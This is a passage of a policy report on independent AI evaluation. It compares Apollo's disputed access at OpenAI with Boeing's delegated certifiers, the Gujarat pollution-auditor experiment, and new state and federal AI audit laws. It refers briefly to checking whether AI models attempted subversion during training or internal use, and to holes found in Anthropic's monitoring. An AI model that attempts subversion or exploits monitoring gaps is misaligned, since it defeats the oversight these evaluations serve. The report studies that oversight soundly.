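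The two descriptions are compatible, because the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI has ever done is still one stage in the training of one model. Chen and Meinke disagree about whether Apollo will get more access later, as Chen's word "initial" implies, or only this, as Meinke understood.

The records Apollo can see determine how many of the four claims it can assess. Records of a single training run could show whether that run rewarded subversion, although an earlier stage of training might have contributed to the behaviour. They would also help to show whether the model's reasoning was readable at that point. But they could not show whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because OpenAI's staff use models for real work outside the training run. To assess that claim, Apollo needs logs from the company's daily operations over a period long enough for a rare event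 to appear.

Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, reached a similar view in a memo. Its researchers thought the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough for what Apollo was supposed to verify. They predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Neither OpenAI nor Apollo has publicly identified a specific request OpenAI refused, and OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. The three other assessors declined to comment to TechCrunch or didn't reply.

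The public record ends in early December, when the two sides were still negotiating and neither had set a date for Apollo's final report. Apollo also had not said when its four months would begin. If they began with the announcement, they would end in mid-March 2027.

### What an assessor can do when access is too narrow

An assessor in Apollo's position can withdraw, which denies the developer the use of its name. This is easiest before signing, when the assessor has not yet committed staff or accepted confidentiality duties. But the public learns nothing if the assessor withdraws quietly, and the developer can invite someone less demanding. Refusals would put more pressure on developers if several assessors insisted on the same minimum conditions, which is the purpose of standards such as AEF-1. Withdrawing also means losing what the assessment would have revealed. METR and Redwood accepted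 a scope that left out much of the Hugging Face incident, and they still produced the most detailed published account of it.

An assessor can also finish the work and report that it reached no conclusion. Apollo's terms allow this, because each report will list the questions Apollo could not assess. But such a result arrives late and is easy to misread. If Apollo found no subversion in one training run and could not examine internal use, a hurried reader might conclude that an outside body had cleared OpenAI's models. A separate verdict on each of the four claims, with "could not assess" as prominent as the others, would make this mistake less likely. Still, the reported terms do not require OpenAI to hold back a model when its assessor lacks the evidence to judge it.

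Meinke objected in public while the assessment could still change, drawing attention to the problem months before a report could have. Chen replied, also in public, that Apollo may ask for wider access. Apollo has probably lost some goodwill by objecting, and because Meinke didn't name a request that had been refused, outsiders can't judge who is right. An objection is easier to check if it names the data requested, the claim the data bears on and the date of the refusal, as far as the assessor's confidentiality agreement allows.

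The August investigation offers a less confrontational model for resolving access disputes. In a private report to OpenAI, METR and Redwood complained that their data was incomplete, and the company responded with two more days on site and better data. OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny and needed a credible outside account of the breach. The researchers were also free to publish the investigation's limits, so leaving the gaps open would have embarrassed OpenAI. Without those two conditions, a developer could ignore a private complaint. If Apollo and OpenAI cannot agree on what their contract covers, neither can ask an outside body for a binding ruling, because none of the reported terms provides for one.

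## Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

In American aviation, many of the people who decide whether an aircraft meets safety rules work for its manufacturer. Unlike Apollo's team at OpenAI, they have the backing of a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since 2020, federal law has also forbidden their managers to interfere with their decisions. Boeing has more than a thousand such employees. Surveys and investigations over the past decade show how much pressure they felt before and after the law changed.

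### How the delegation works

Congress has let federal aviation officials delegate some of their work since the 1920s. A 2005 rule extended this to whole companies through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a manufacturer's staff make official findings and issue certificates for the FAA. Boeing has held such an authorisation since 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, the report of an expert panel that Congress required, describes how it works.

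Suppose Boeing redesigns a part of the wing. Its design engineers run tests and write up the evidence that the part complies with the regulations. Another Boeing employee, in the company's ODA unit, then examines the evidence and approves or rejects the design on the FAA's behalf. Other unit members witness tests or inspect finished aircraft. While they do this work, unit members are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing still pays them and decides whether to promote them.

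Companies' Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) units routinely handle more than 90% of the certification work on large aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* (2022). The FAA oversees the units and still decides whether to certify a new model. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes.

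### The evidence of pressure

In November 2016, at the height of the work to certify the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees who certify its aircraft for the FAA about undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, and they appear in the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39%, or roughly 200, believed they had experienced undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. Their comments mentioned high workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their role for the FAA and their role as Boeing's technical experts.

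The survey measured what people perceived, so it does not show whether pressure led anyone to approve something unsafe. The committee's account also gives no response rate. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out to the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure, but an employee can know the procedure and still think it unwise to use it.

*Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues* (2019), a Seattle Times investigation republished by HeraldNet, draws on interviews with more than a dozen current and former Boeing engineers. One engineer had insisted on more safety testing, which added delay and expense for Boeing. His peers backed him, but Boeing removed him from the programme less than a month later, before it had done the tests. The newspaper also found that pressure grew after the FAA stopped dealing directly with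 these engineers and went through Boeing's managers instead. Engineers who talk to reporters are not a random sample, so the interviews are better evidence of how managers applied pressure than of how often they did.

Besides the survey, the House committee's staff collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records, conducted two dozen official interviews and drew on five hearings over 18 months. They concluded that concerns about cost and schedule had greatly influenced the aircraft's design and production, and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. Democratic staff wrote the report, so readers may discount some of its harsher language. The survey figures are harder to dismiss because they come from Boeing's own presentation.

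In August 2020, the FAA proposed two fines totaling about $1.25 million over events at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure on Safety Oversight* (2020) reports that the FAA accused at least four managers, including a vice president, of pressuring unit members between September 2018 and May 2019. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers at Airplane* (2020), the alleged conduct included harassing unit members to inspect faster and threatening to replace them. Boeing also allegedly refused to interview a highly qualified unit manager for a promotion after the manager reported undue pressure.

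According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA nevertheless said the unit had done its job properly and the aircraft were safe to fly. If so, the unit members withstood the pressure, though at least one of them suffered for it. Boeing settled both cases in 2021 for $1.21 million, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, examined the certification of the 737 MAX and found a more basic problem. FAA and Boeing representatives confirmed to the auditors that the same engineer had sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA as a unit member, according to a passage quoted by World of Aviation. The finding does not establish how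 often this happened. An engineer in that position may be too lenient even without pressure from a manager, because rejecting the design means admitting a mistake.

The auditors acknowledged that the FAA had taken steps against undue pressure at Boeing, but they doubted that the agency's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of their recommendations.

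### What the 2020 Act changed

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The Act's central protection for unit members is now section 44742 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*. The section prohibits supervisors at manufacturers of large passenger or cargo aircraft from interfering with a unit member's work for the FAA, and those who do can personally face a civil penalty. The FAA must also keep trying to eliminate or minimise interference.

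The law defines interference in two ways. The first covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would conclude were meant to improperly influence the unit member. The second covers duties outside the unit that conflict with the member's work for the FAA. The second definition doesn't require intent, so it can apply to a company that gives someone two incompatible jobs.

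It is harder to catch a manager who says nothing during the certification but gives the unit member a poor performance rating six months later. The rating is neither a threat nor a conflicting duty, and the manager can usually give another reason for it. Yet a unit member who expects such a rating may be as reluctant to reject a design as one who has been threatened.

Unit members must report interference promptly. This duty gives them a respectable reason to complain, since they can tell a manager that the law requires it. But employees who are too frightened to report break the law themselves.

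The Act also restored the direct link with the regulator that Boeing's engineers had lost. At the largest manufacturers, the FAA must assign unit members advisers with appropriate expertise, who explain its policies and monitor the unit's performance. Boeing's chief safety officer told Aviation Week that every unit member now had at least one named contact at the FAA. A neighbouring section of the code covers the approval of unit members, which gives the FAA a say in whom Boeing appoints. Without that say, a company could avoid conflict by appointing compliant people it would never need to interfere with.

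### Whether the pressure stopped

Boeing's later surveys suggest a large improvement. In May 2022 a firm called Integrity Lab surveyed about 1,000 unit members at Boeing's request, and 71% responded. The share who had encountered interference, or thought they had, was about a third of the share in Boeing's own 2019 survey.

| Survey | Conducted by | Responses | Experienced pressure or interference | Worried about retaliation for reporting it |
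|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 | 39% | Not given by the House committee |
| 2019 | Boeing | About 600 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022 | Integrity Lab, for Boeing | About 710 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

Aviation Week warns against a direct comparison because an outside firm ran the last survey and the FAA helped develop its questions. Boeing also published only a summary. Fear of retaliation fell less than reported interference did. People who are afraid to report a problem to their employer may also hide it in a survey their employer commissioned, particularly one that asks about their location and job.

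Even if the improvement is real, the Act may not have caused it. In 2021 Boeing separated the management of its ODA unit from its design engineers, and the whole company was under intense scrutiny after the crashes. In June 2022 the FAA still asked for further protection against interference, and it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the usual five.

The Act had also required the expert panel, which worked from March 2023 to February 2024. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA staff. It concluded that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation. The panel worried most about pay and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first.

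Some unit members told the panel that their managers treated them differently, or changed their assignments, after they raised concerns about interference. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing also involved an engineer's company supervisor, who controlled the engineer's pay and career, in the annual audit of the work done for the FAA. A manager whose project was set back by an engineer's rejection could therefore help judge that engineer.

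Employees could complain through several channels, including an ombudsperson and an internal reporting system called Speak Up. But interviewees distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity, and most preferred to go to their manager. A manager could also end up investigating a complaint from within their own reporting line. When the panel asked for data on whether Boeing's measures to protect the unit's decisions were working, the company provided none.

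The panel found that retaliation remained possible and gave examples, but could not say how common it was. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the panel's report, and some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel also included FAA staff, among them the manager of the office that oversees Boeing's certification work, so it was not fully independent of the regulator.

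Two later cases fit the panel's concerns. In April 2024 the engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), alleged that two engineers it represents had received identical negative evaluations after Boeing's management disliked their work for the FAA. Such evaluations affect raises, promotions and the risk of a layoff at Boeing.

In the other case, the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing in September 2025. The violations took place between September 2023 and February 2024, three years after Congress banned interference. Most of the announcement concerned hundreds of quality control faults, but the FAA also found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards, according to the full statement quoted by Travel Tomorrow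 (2025).

This is the clearest evidence that the ban did not end the pressure. It also shows that the regulator can discover an incident and act on it. But the FAA proposed to fine the company, and mentioned no penalty for the individual in its announcement.

### When the regulator overrules the certifier

The FAA's final say should protect unit members, because a company gains little by forcing an approval that the FAA can reverse. But the company can also appeal to FAA managers. The House committee found that these managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (quoted in Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020).

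In 2015, several FAA specialists refused to endorse the agency's position on what would happen if a 737 MAX engine burst, according to the U.S. House's published record of an October 2019 hearing. They considered the design non-compliant because a fragment could cut the cable that controls the rudder. The FAA replied that the regulation left room for judgement and that changing the design seemed impractical so late in the programme. It asked Boeing to show that any added risk was negligible. The issue was separate from the flight control software involved in the crashes.

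The FAA may have been right about what was practical, but its reply meant that a manufacturer could weaken a safety objection by letting the programme advance until a change became too expensive. The specialists did at least get their objections and the agency's answers into a written record that Congress could later examine.

The 2020 Act did not solve this problem. FAA staff told the panel about cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting them. The panel recommended that managers consult the oversight team before deciding a disputed point. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including this one, in a September 2024 statement, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

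### How AI evaluators differ

Boeing's managers know which unit member rejected a design because they work at the same company. The law therefore punishes interference rather than hiding the certifier's name. It has worked best against open threats and worst against decisions about pay and careers, which managers routinely make for legitimate reasons.

An outside evaluator of AI avoids some of the pressure that Boeing's ODA employees face. Anthropic cannot cut a METR researcher's salary or give them a bad performance rating, and OpenAI has no say in who gets promoted at Apollo. But a developer can narrow the evaluator's access or decline to invite it back. Boeing cannot escape scrutiny as easily, because it needs the FAA's certificate to sell a new aircraft model. Even if it dismissed its whole ODA unit, it would still have to satisfy the FAA that the aircraft complied.

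A member of Boeing's certification unit who comes under pressure can call a named official at an agency that can fine Boeing or shorten its authorisation. In most places AI evaluators have no regulator to turn to. When Apollo thought its access was too narrow, its head of research complained on social media. A ban on interfering with AI evaluators would have to cover cuts in access, and it would need a public body to receive complaints and penalise developers.

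The developers' own safety staff, whose pay and jobs depend on the company, may be the closest counterparts to Boeing's unit members. A rule that protected only the outside evaluator would not have protected Tomek Korbak, METR's main contact at OpenAI, when the company dismissed him.

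## An experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat

Boeing still pays the employees who certify its aircraft for the regulator. The best evidence on what happens when someone else pays the evaluators comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. In a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, researchers stopped about half of the plants in the study from choosing and paying their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these plants' auditors became far more truthful and that the dirtiest of these plants cut their pollution.

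### Readings just below the limit

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that supported the experiment. Each plant in the later study had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and report the results to the regulator.

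The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical plant in the sample cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

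To check the reports, the researchers sent independent teams to measure the same pollutants at the same points in the plants, soon after the auditors' visits. For particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and placed 73% in the narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The independent teams found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

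The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit but the repeat measurements did not, so the clustering can't be explained by plants spending just enough on filters to stay legal. The repeat measurements also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because writing down a safe number cost less than measuring. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

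### What the researchers changed

The sample was all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them in the treatment group, and the other 240 kept the old system as a comparison group. For the treatment group, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
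2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit. The researchers had raised this money for the study, so the experiment did not test whether plants would finance such a pool themselves.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
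4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of comparison plants. These checks had no consequences for the auditors and were used only to measure how accurate the old system was.

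### More honest reports and less pollution

| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Random auditor, central pay and repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings on all pollutants falsely reported as legal | about 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 81%, which is the source of the usually quoted 80% figure. In both groups, roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When the researchers reweighted the data so that the plants that filed resembled the whole sample, the fall was still 19 points. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the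 repeat checks found.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. They reported more violations at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at plants that had hired them directly, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms joining the new scheme while dishonest ones stayed away. This is the most relevant result for AI evaluators because it suggests that the terms of the job can bias a report, whoever does the work.

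The effect on pollution is less certain. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, whether or not they had filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. On one common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so even a large fall could leave a plant well over the limit.

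Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the estimated reduction larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were those furthest above it.

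The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since plants slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

### Which part of the package worked

Every plant in the treatment group had an auditor who was randomly assigned, paid from a central pool and subject to repeat checks. The experiment therefore can't show how much each measure contributed, and the researchers had too few plants to test them separately. It supports pooled funding only in combination with random assignment and checks on the auditors' work.

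Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. A higher fee alone would change little, since an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Repeat checks would give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring pollution.

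There is some evidence on the individual parts of the treatment, though it doesn't come from random assignment. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. The comparison group shows no similar jump, which makes it less likely that some other change at the same time was the cause. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at comparison plants after a recent repeat check, presumably because they realised that someone might check them there too.

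### What India adopted

Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent and introduced the new system only in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, credits the experiment with this reform. However, the regulator left out the important step of hiring academics to repeat measurements on site. 3ie found that as of 2019 officials still scrutinised the audit reports themselves instead. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later.

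Without repeat checks, the regulator also lacks the data to tell whether the reform has kept auditors honest. Random assignment stops a plant from choosing its auditor, but the plant can still offer a bribe to whichever auditor arrives. The 80% figure from the experiment therefore may not apply to the system Gujarat actually runs.

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model but changed nothing, so plants there still certified their own compliance in 2019. Unlike Gujarat, which had a system of outside auditors because of the court order, these states had no such system to reform.

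In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment and bar auditors with family or financial ties to a project. But the rules also allow audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the project's owner), without explaining how this fits with random assignment. They leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. A central agency must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include repeat measurements.

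That agency's independence also matters. The government has given the job to the National Productivity Council, whose president is the commerce and industry minister, according to Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms*. Debadityo Sinha of Vidhi Legal, a policy research group, had earlier warned that an agency without independence could yield to pressure from industry or government. A central body can remove the plant's influence over auditors but still have its own reasons to prefer favourable reports.

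### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, usually for a fee from the borrower or the bank selling the debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage-backed investments could show a deal to several agencies and pay only the one whose rating they used. An agency that insisted on a stricter rating risked losing the fee.

Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies from 2011 that fit this account. Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks sell in slices. The team that monitored ratings after issue was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between the two teams' ratings predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors.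 The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Neither study was an experiment, so they are weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat results. But they show that a similar bias can appear in expert opinions, which can be skewed without anyone inventing a measurement.

Reforms after the crisis mostly left the client in charge. In 2008 New York's attorney general and the rating agencies agreed to require payment up front, which made shopping around more expensive. Federal law later restricted the other services an agency could sell to its clients. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any audit market that had fundamentally changed the auditor's incentives.

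### Checking an AI evaluator's work

Some findings about AI models can be rechecked, like a pollution reading. A second team could rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model with the same tools, or try to reproduce one of the holes METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. Random repeat checks could expose an evaluator who skipped tests or misreported the results. The developer would have to keep the tested version available and give the second team access.

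The cost of repeating an evaluator's work would vary widely. A proper audit in Gujarat cost about $800, while METR estimated that it used $400,000 in model credits to investigate the Hugging Face breach. It is realistic to repeat a sample of individual tests, but rarely would it be realistic to repeat a whole investigation like METR's.

A safety judgement is much harder to check because it often has no agreed true value. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and no instrument can settle that question. If a second evaluator reached a milder conclusion, either evaluator could be wrong. Paying evaluators for agreement, as the researchers did in Gujarat, could reward them for guessing what the next team would conclude, and an evaluator who reported a danger that others had missed would lose money.

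Researchers could still look for bias across many evaluations. If evaluators consistently reported fewer problems when developers hired them than when an outside body assigned them to similar models, the method of hiring would be a likely cause, even if nobody knew the correct result of any single evaluation. But this comparison needs a large sample, which Gujarat's hundreds of similar plants could provide. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each model is different.

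Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable. In the first year, 42 certified firms in Gujarat offered the same standard service. AI evaluators are more specialised, and an expert in biological weapons could not replace a team that studies whether models hide their goals. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor must first learn a client's affairs, which would suit teams like METR's at Anthropic. But auditors in Gujarat spent about a day at a plant on each visit, so the experiment gives little evidence about evaluators who spend months in a developer's office.

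Gujarat's plants also had less freedom to refuse an audit than AI developers have. The regulator could close a plant that did not file an audit, but many plants failed to file. The data suggest that these included some of the dirtiest plants in the comparison group. An AI developer that expects a bad result can usually decline an evaluation without breaking any law. Even if it accepts and the report is honest, the developer may have no more reason to act on the findings than the plants slightly above the limit had, unless someone can penalise it.

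## State laws and federal bills on independent AI evaluation

A developer that turns away an outside evaluator usually breaks no law, but starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an auditor every year. California passed two laws in 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. Under a bill in Congress, federally licensed organisations would assess the biggest companies every six months. None of these measures lets an evaluator stop a developer from releasing a model.

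### Illinois: a compulsory audit of compliance

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party for a yearly audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety. Illinois copied much of California's and New York's earlier frontier AI laws, neither of which requires an audit.

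The auditor examines whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. Because the main obligations are to publish safety practices and report serious incidents, a company could pass the audit with a model that the auditor considers dangerous. But whether a company filed a report on time has a definite answer, so an auditor who wants to please the client has less room to distort the findings.

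The developer hires the auditor, so it can look for a lenient one. The Act gives some protection to the people auditors need to talk to. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections for employees who raise AI safety concerns. These rules may not help someone in the position of Tomek Korbak, METR's former contact at OpenAI, who says the company dismissed him over his ordinary working contact with an evaluator, because an employee who explains a dataset to an outsider is not necessarily raising a concern.

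### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a public authority has designated or licensed to assess AI systems. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the application process. Evaluators can then choose to apply. The law states that developers do not have to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California.

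When writing the criteria, the agency must consider whether an applicant depends on the assessed company for its operations or management, and whether it can reach conclusions free from the company's control. An IVO may take payment from the company at market rates, but the amount cannot depend on the result. METR takes no fees, so it would easily satisfy the payment rule. It could have more trouble showing operational independence, because it relies on developers for free computing credits and early access to models, and the agency will have to decide whether that counts as dependence.

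SB 813 requires each independent verification organization (IVO) to report every year on its methods, funding and any changes to its governance, but not on what it found at any company. Under the bill, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if one of these bodies had certified the model. A later version reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators eventually dropped both provisions. Either would have made a favourable certificate worth a great deal of money to a developer, which would have increased the pressure on whoever issued it. Without them, developers have less reason to seek an assessment.

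AB 1405 regulates a broader group, anyone who audits the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public state register may sell or carry out such audits. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), contains the most detailed independence rules of the new state laws:

- An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count.
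- It may not audit a system or process that it designed, built or ran for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

The mention of business relationships matters because a rule covering only audit fees would miss ties like Accenture's. Accenture helps promote Anthropic's products while its subsidiary Faculty evaluates Anthropic's safeguards. The rule on jobs is weaker than in an earlier version, which barred auditors from working for a client within 12 months of finishing an audit. The final law lets them accept an offer the day after the audit ends. Licensed accounting firms can follow their own professional code instead of these rules.

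AB 1405 also bars an audit firm from retaliating against employees who report that the firm has broken the law. This could help a junior auditor whose superiors want to soften a finding to keep a client. The ban does not cover developers, so it does not protect an audit firm whose client cuts its access or hires another auditor the next year.

The auditor has to give its report to the client and nobody else. The report must list deficiencies, possible remedies and any material gaps in evidence or access, so a complaint like Apollo's would at least be formally documented. Any individual, presumably including the client's employees, can report an auditor to the state for misconduct. An auditor facing removal from the register gets written notice and a chance to contest the removal.

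### Pilots and studies elsewhere

In May 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a small trial in which the state can select up to five expert-led organisations to assess AI systems against the state's own risk standards (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). This lets a public body decide which organisations qualify and what they measure, both of which developers usually control or influence. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether such organisations would be feasible, and legislators in Ohio have proposed a voluntary licence.

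Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree that, in addition to doing their own testing, they will have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The developer appoints the evaluator and considers the results when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

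### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed IVO. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have issued the licences. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the two representatives then split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to a single committee. The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July.

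The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up two kinds of review. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an IVO for continuous assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies would fall into this top group.

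The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The bill's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Honest experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model meets this standard, because they value its benefits differently.

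At least every six months, the assessment would run as follows:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, at the same time. The report must list weaknesses, recommended corrections and any limits on the IVO's access.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
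4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion. It also publishes its own summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

The IVO would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a finished report. By contrast, Anthropic's older terms with METR would have let the company veto a whole review. The IVO would also have to send a supplementary report within seven days if new information overturned an earlier favourable conclusion.

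### What follows from an adverse finding

The bill does not expressly require a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. It sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failures such as refusing access or not filing a response. A developer that filed a timely response disagreeing with the recommendations would apparently have met its duty, although the IVO's contrary opinion would go to the government. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might require developers to carry out recommendations. But the phrase appears in a list of rules about IVOs, so it may apply only to them.

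If an IVO concludes that the danger is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can lead to prison.

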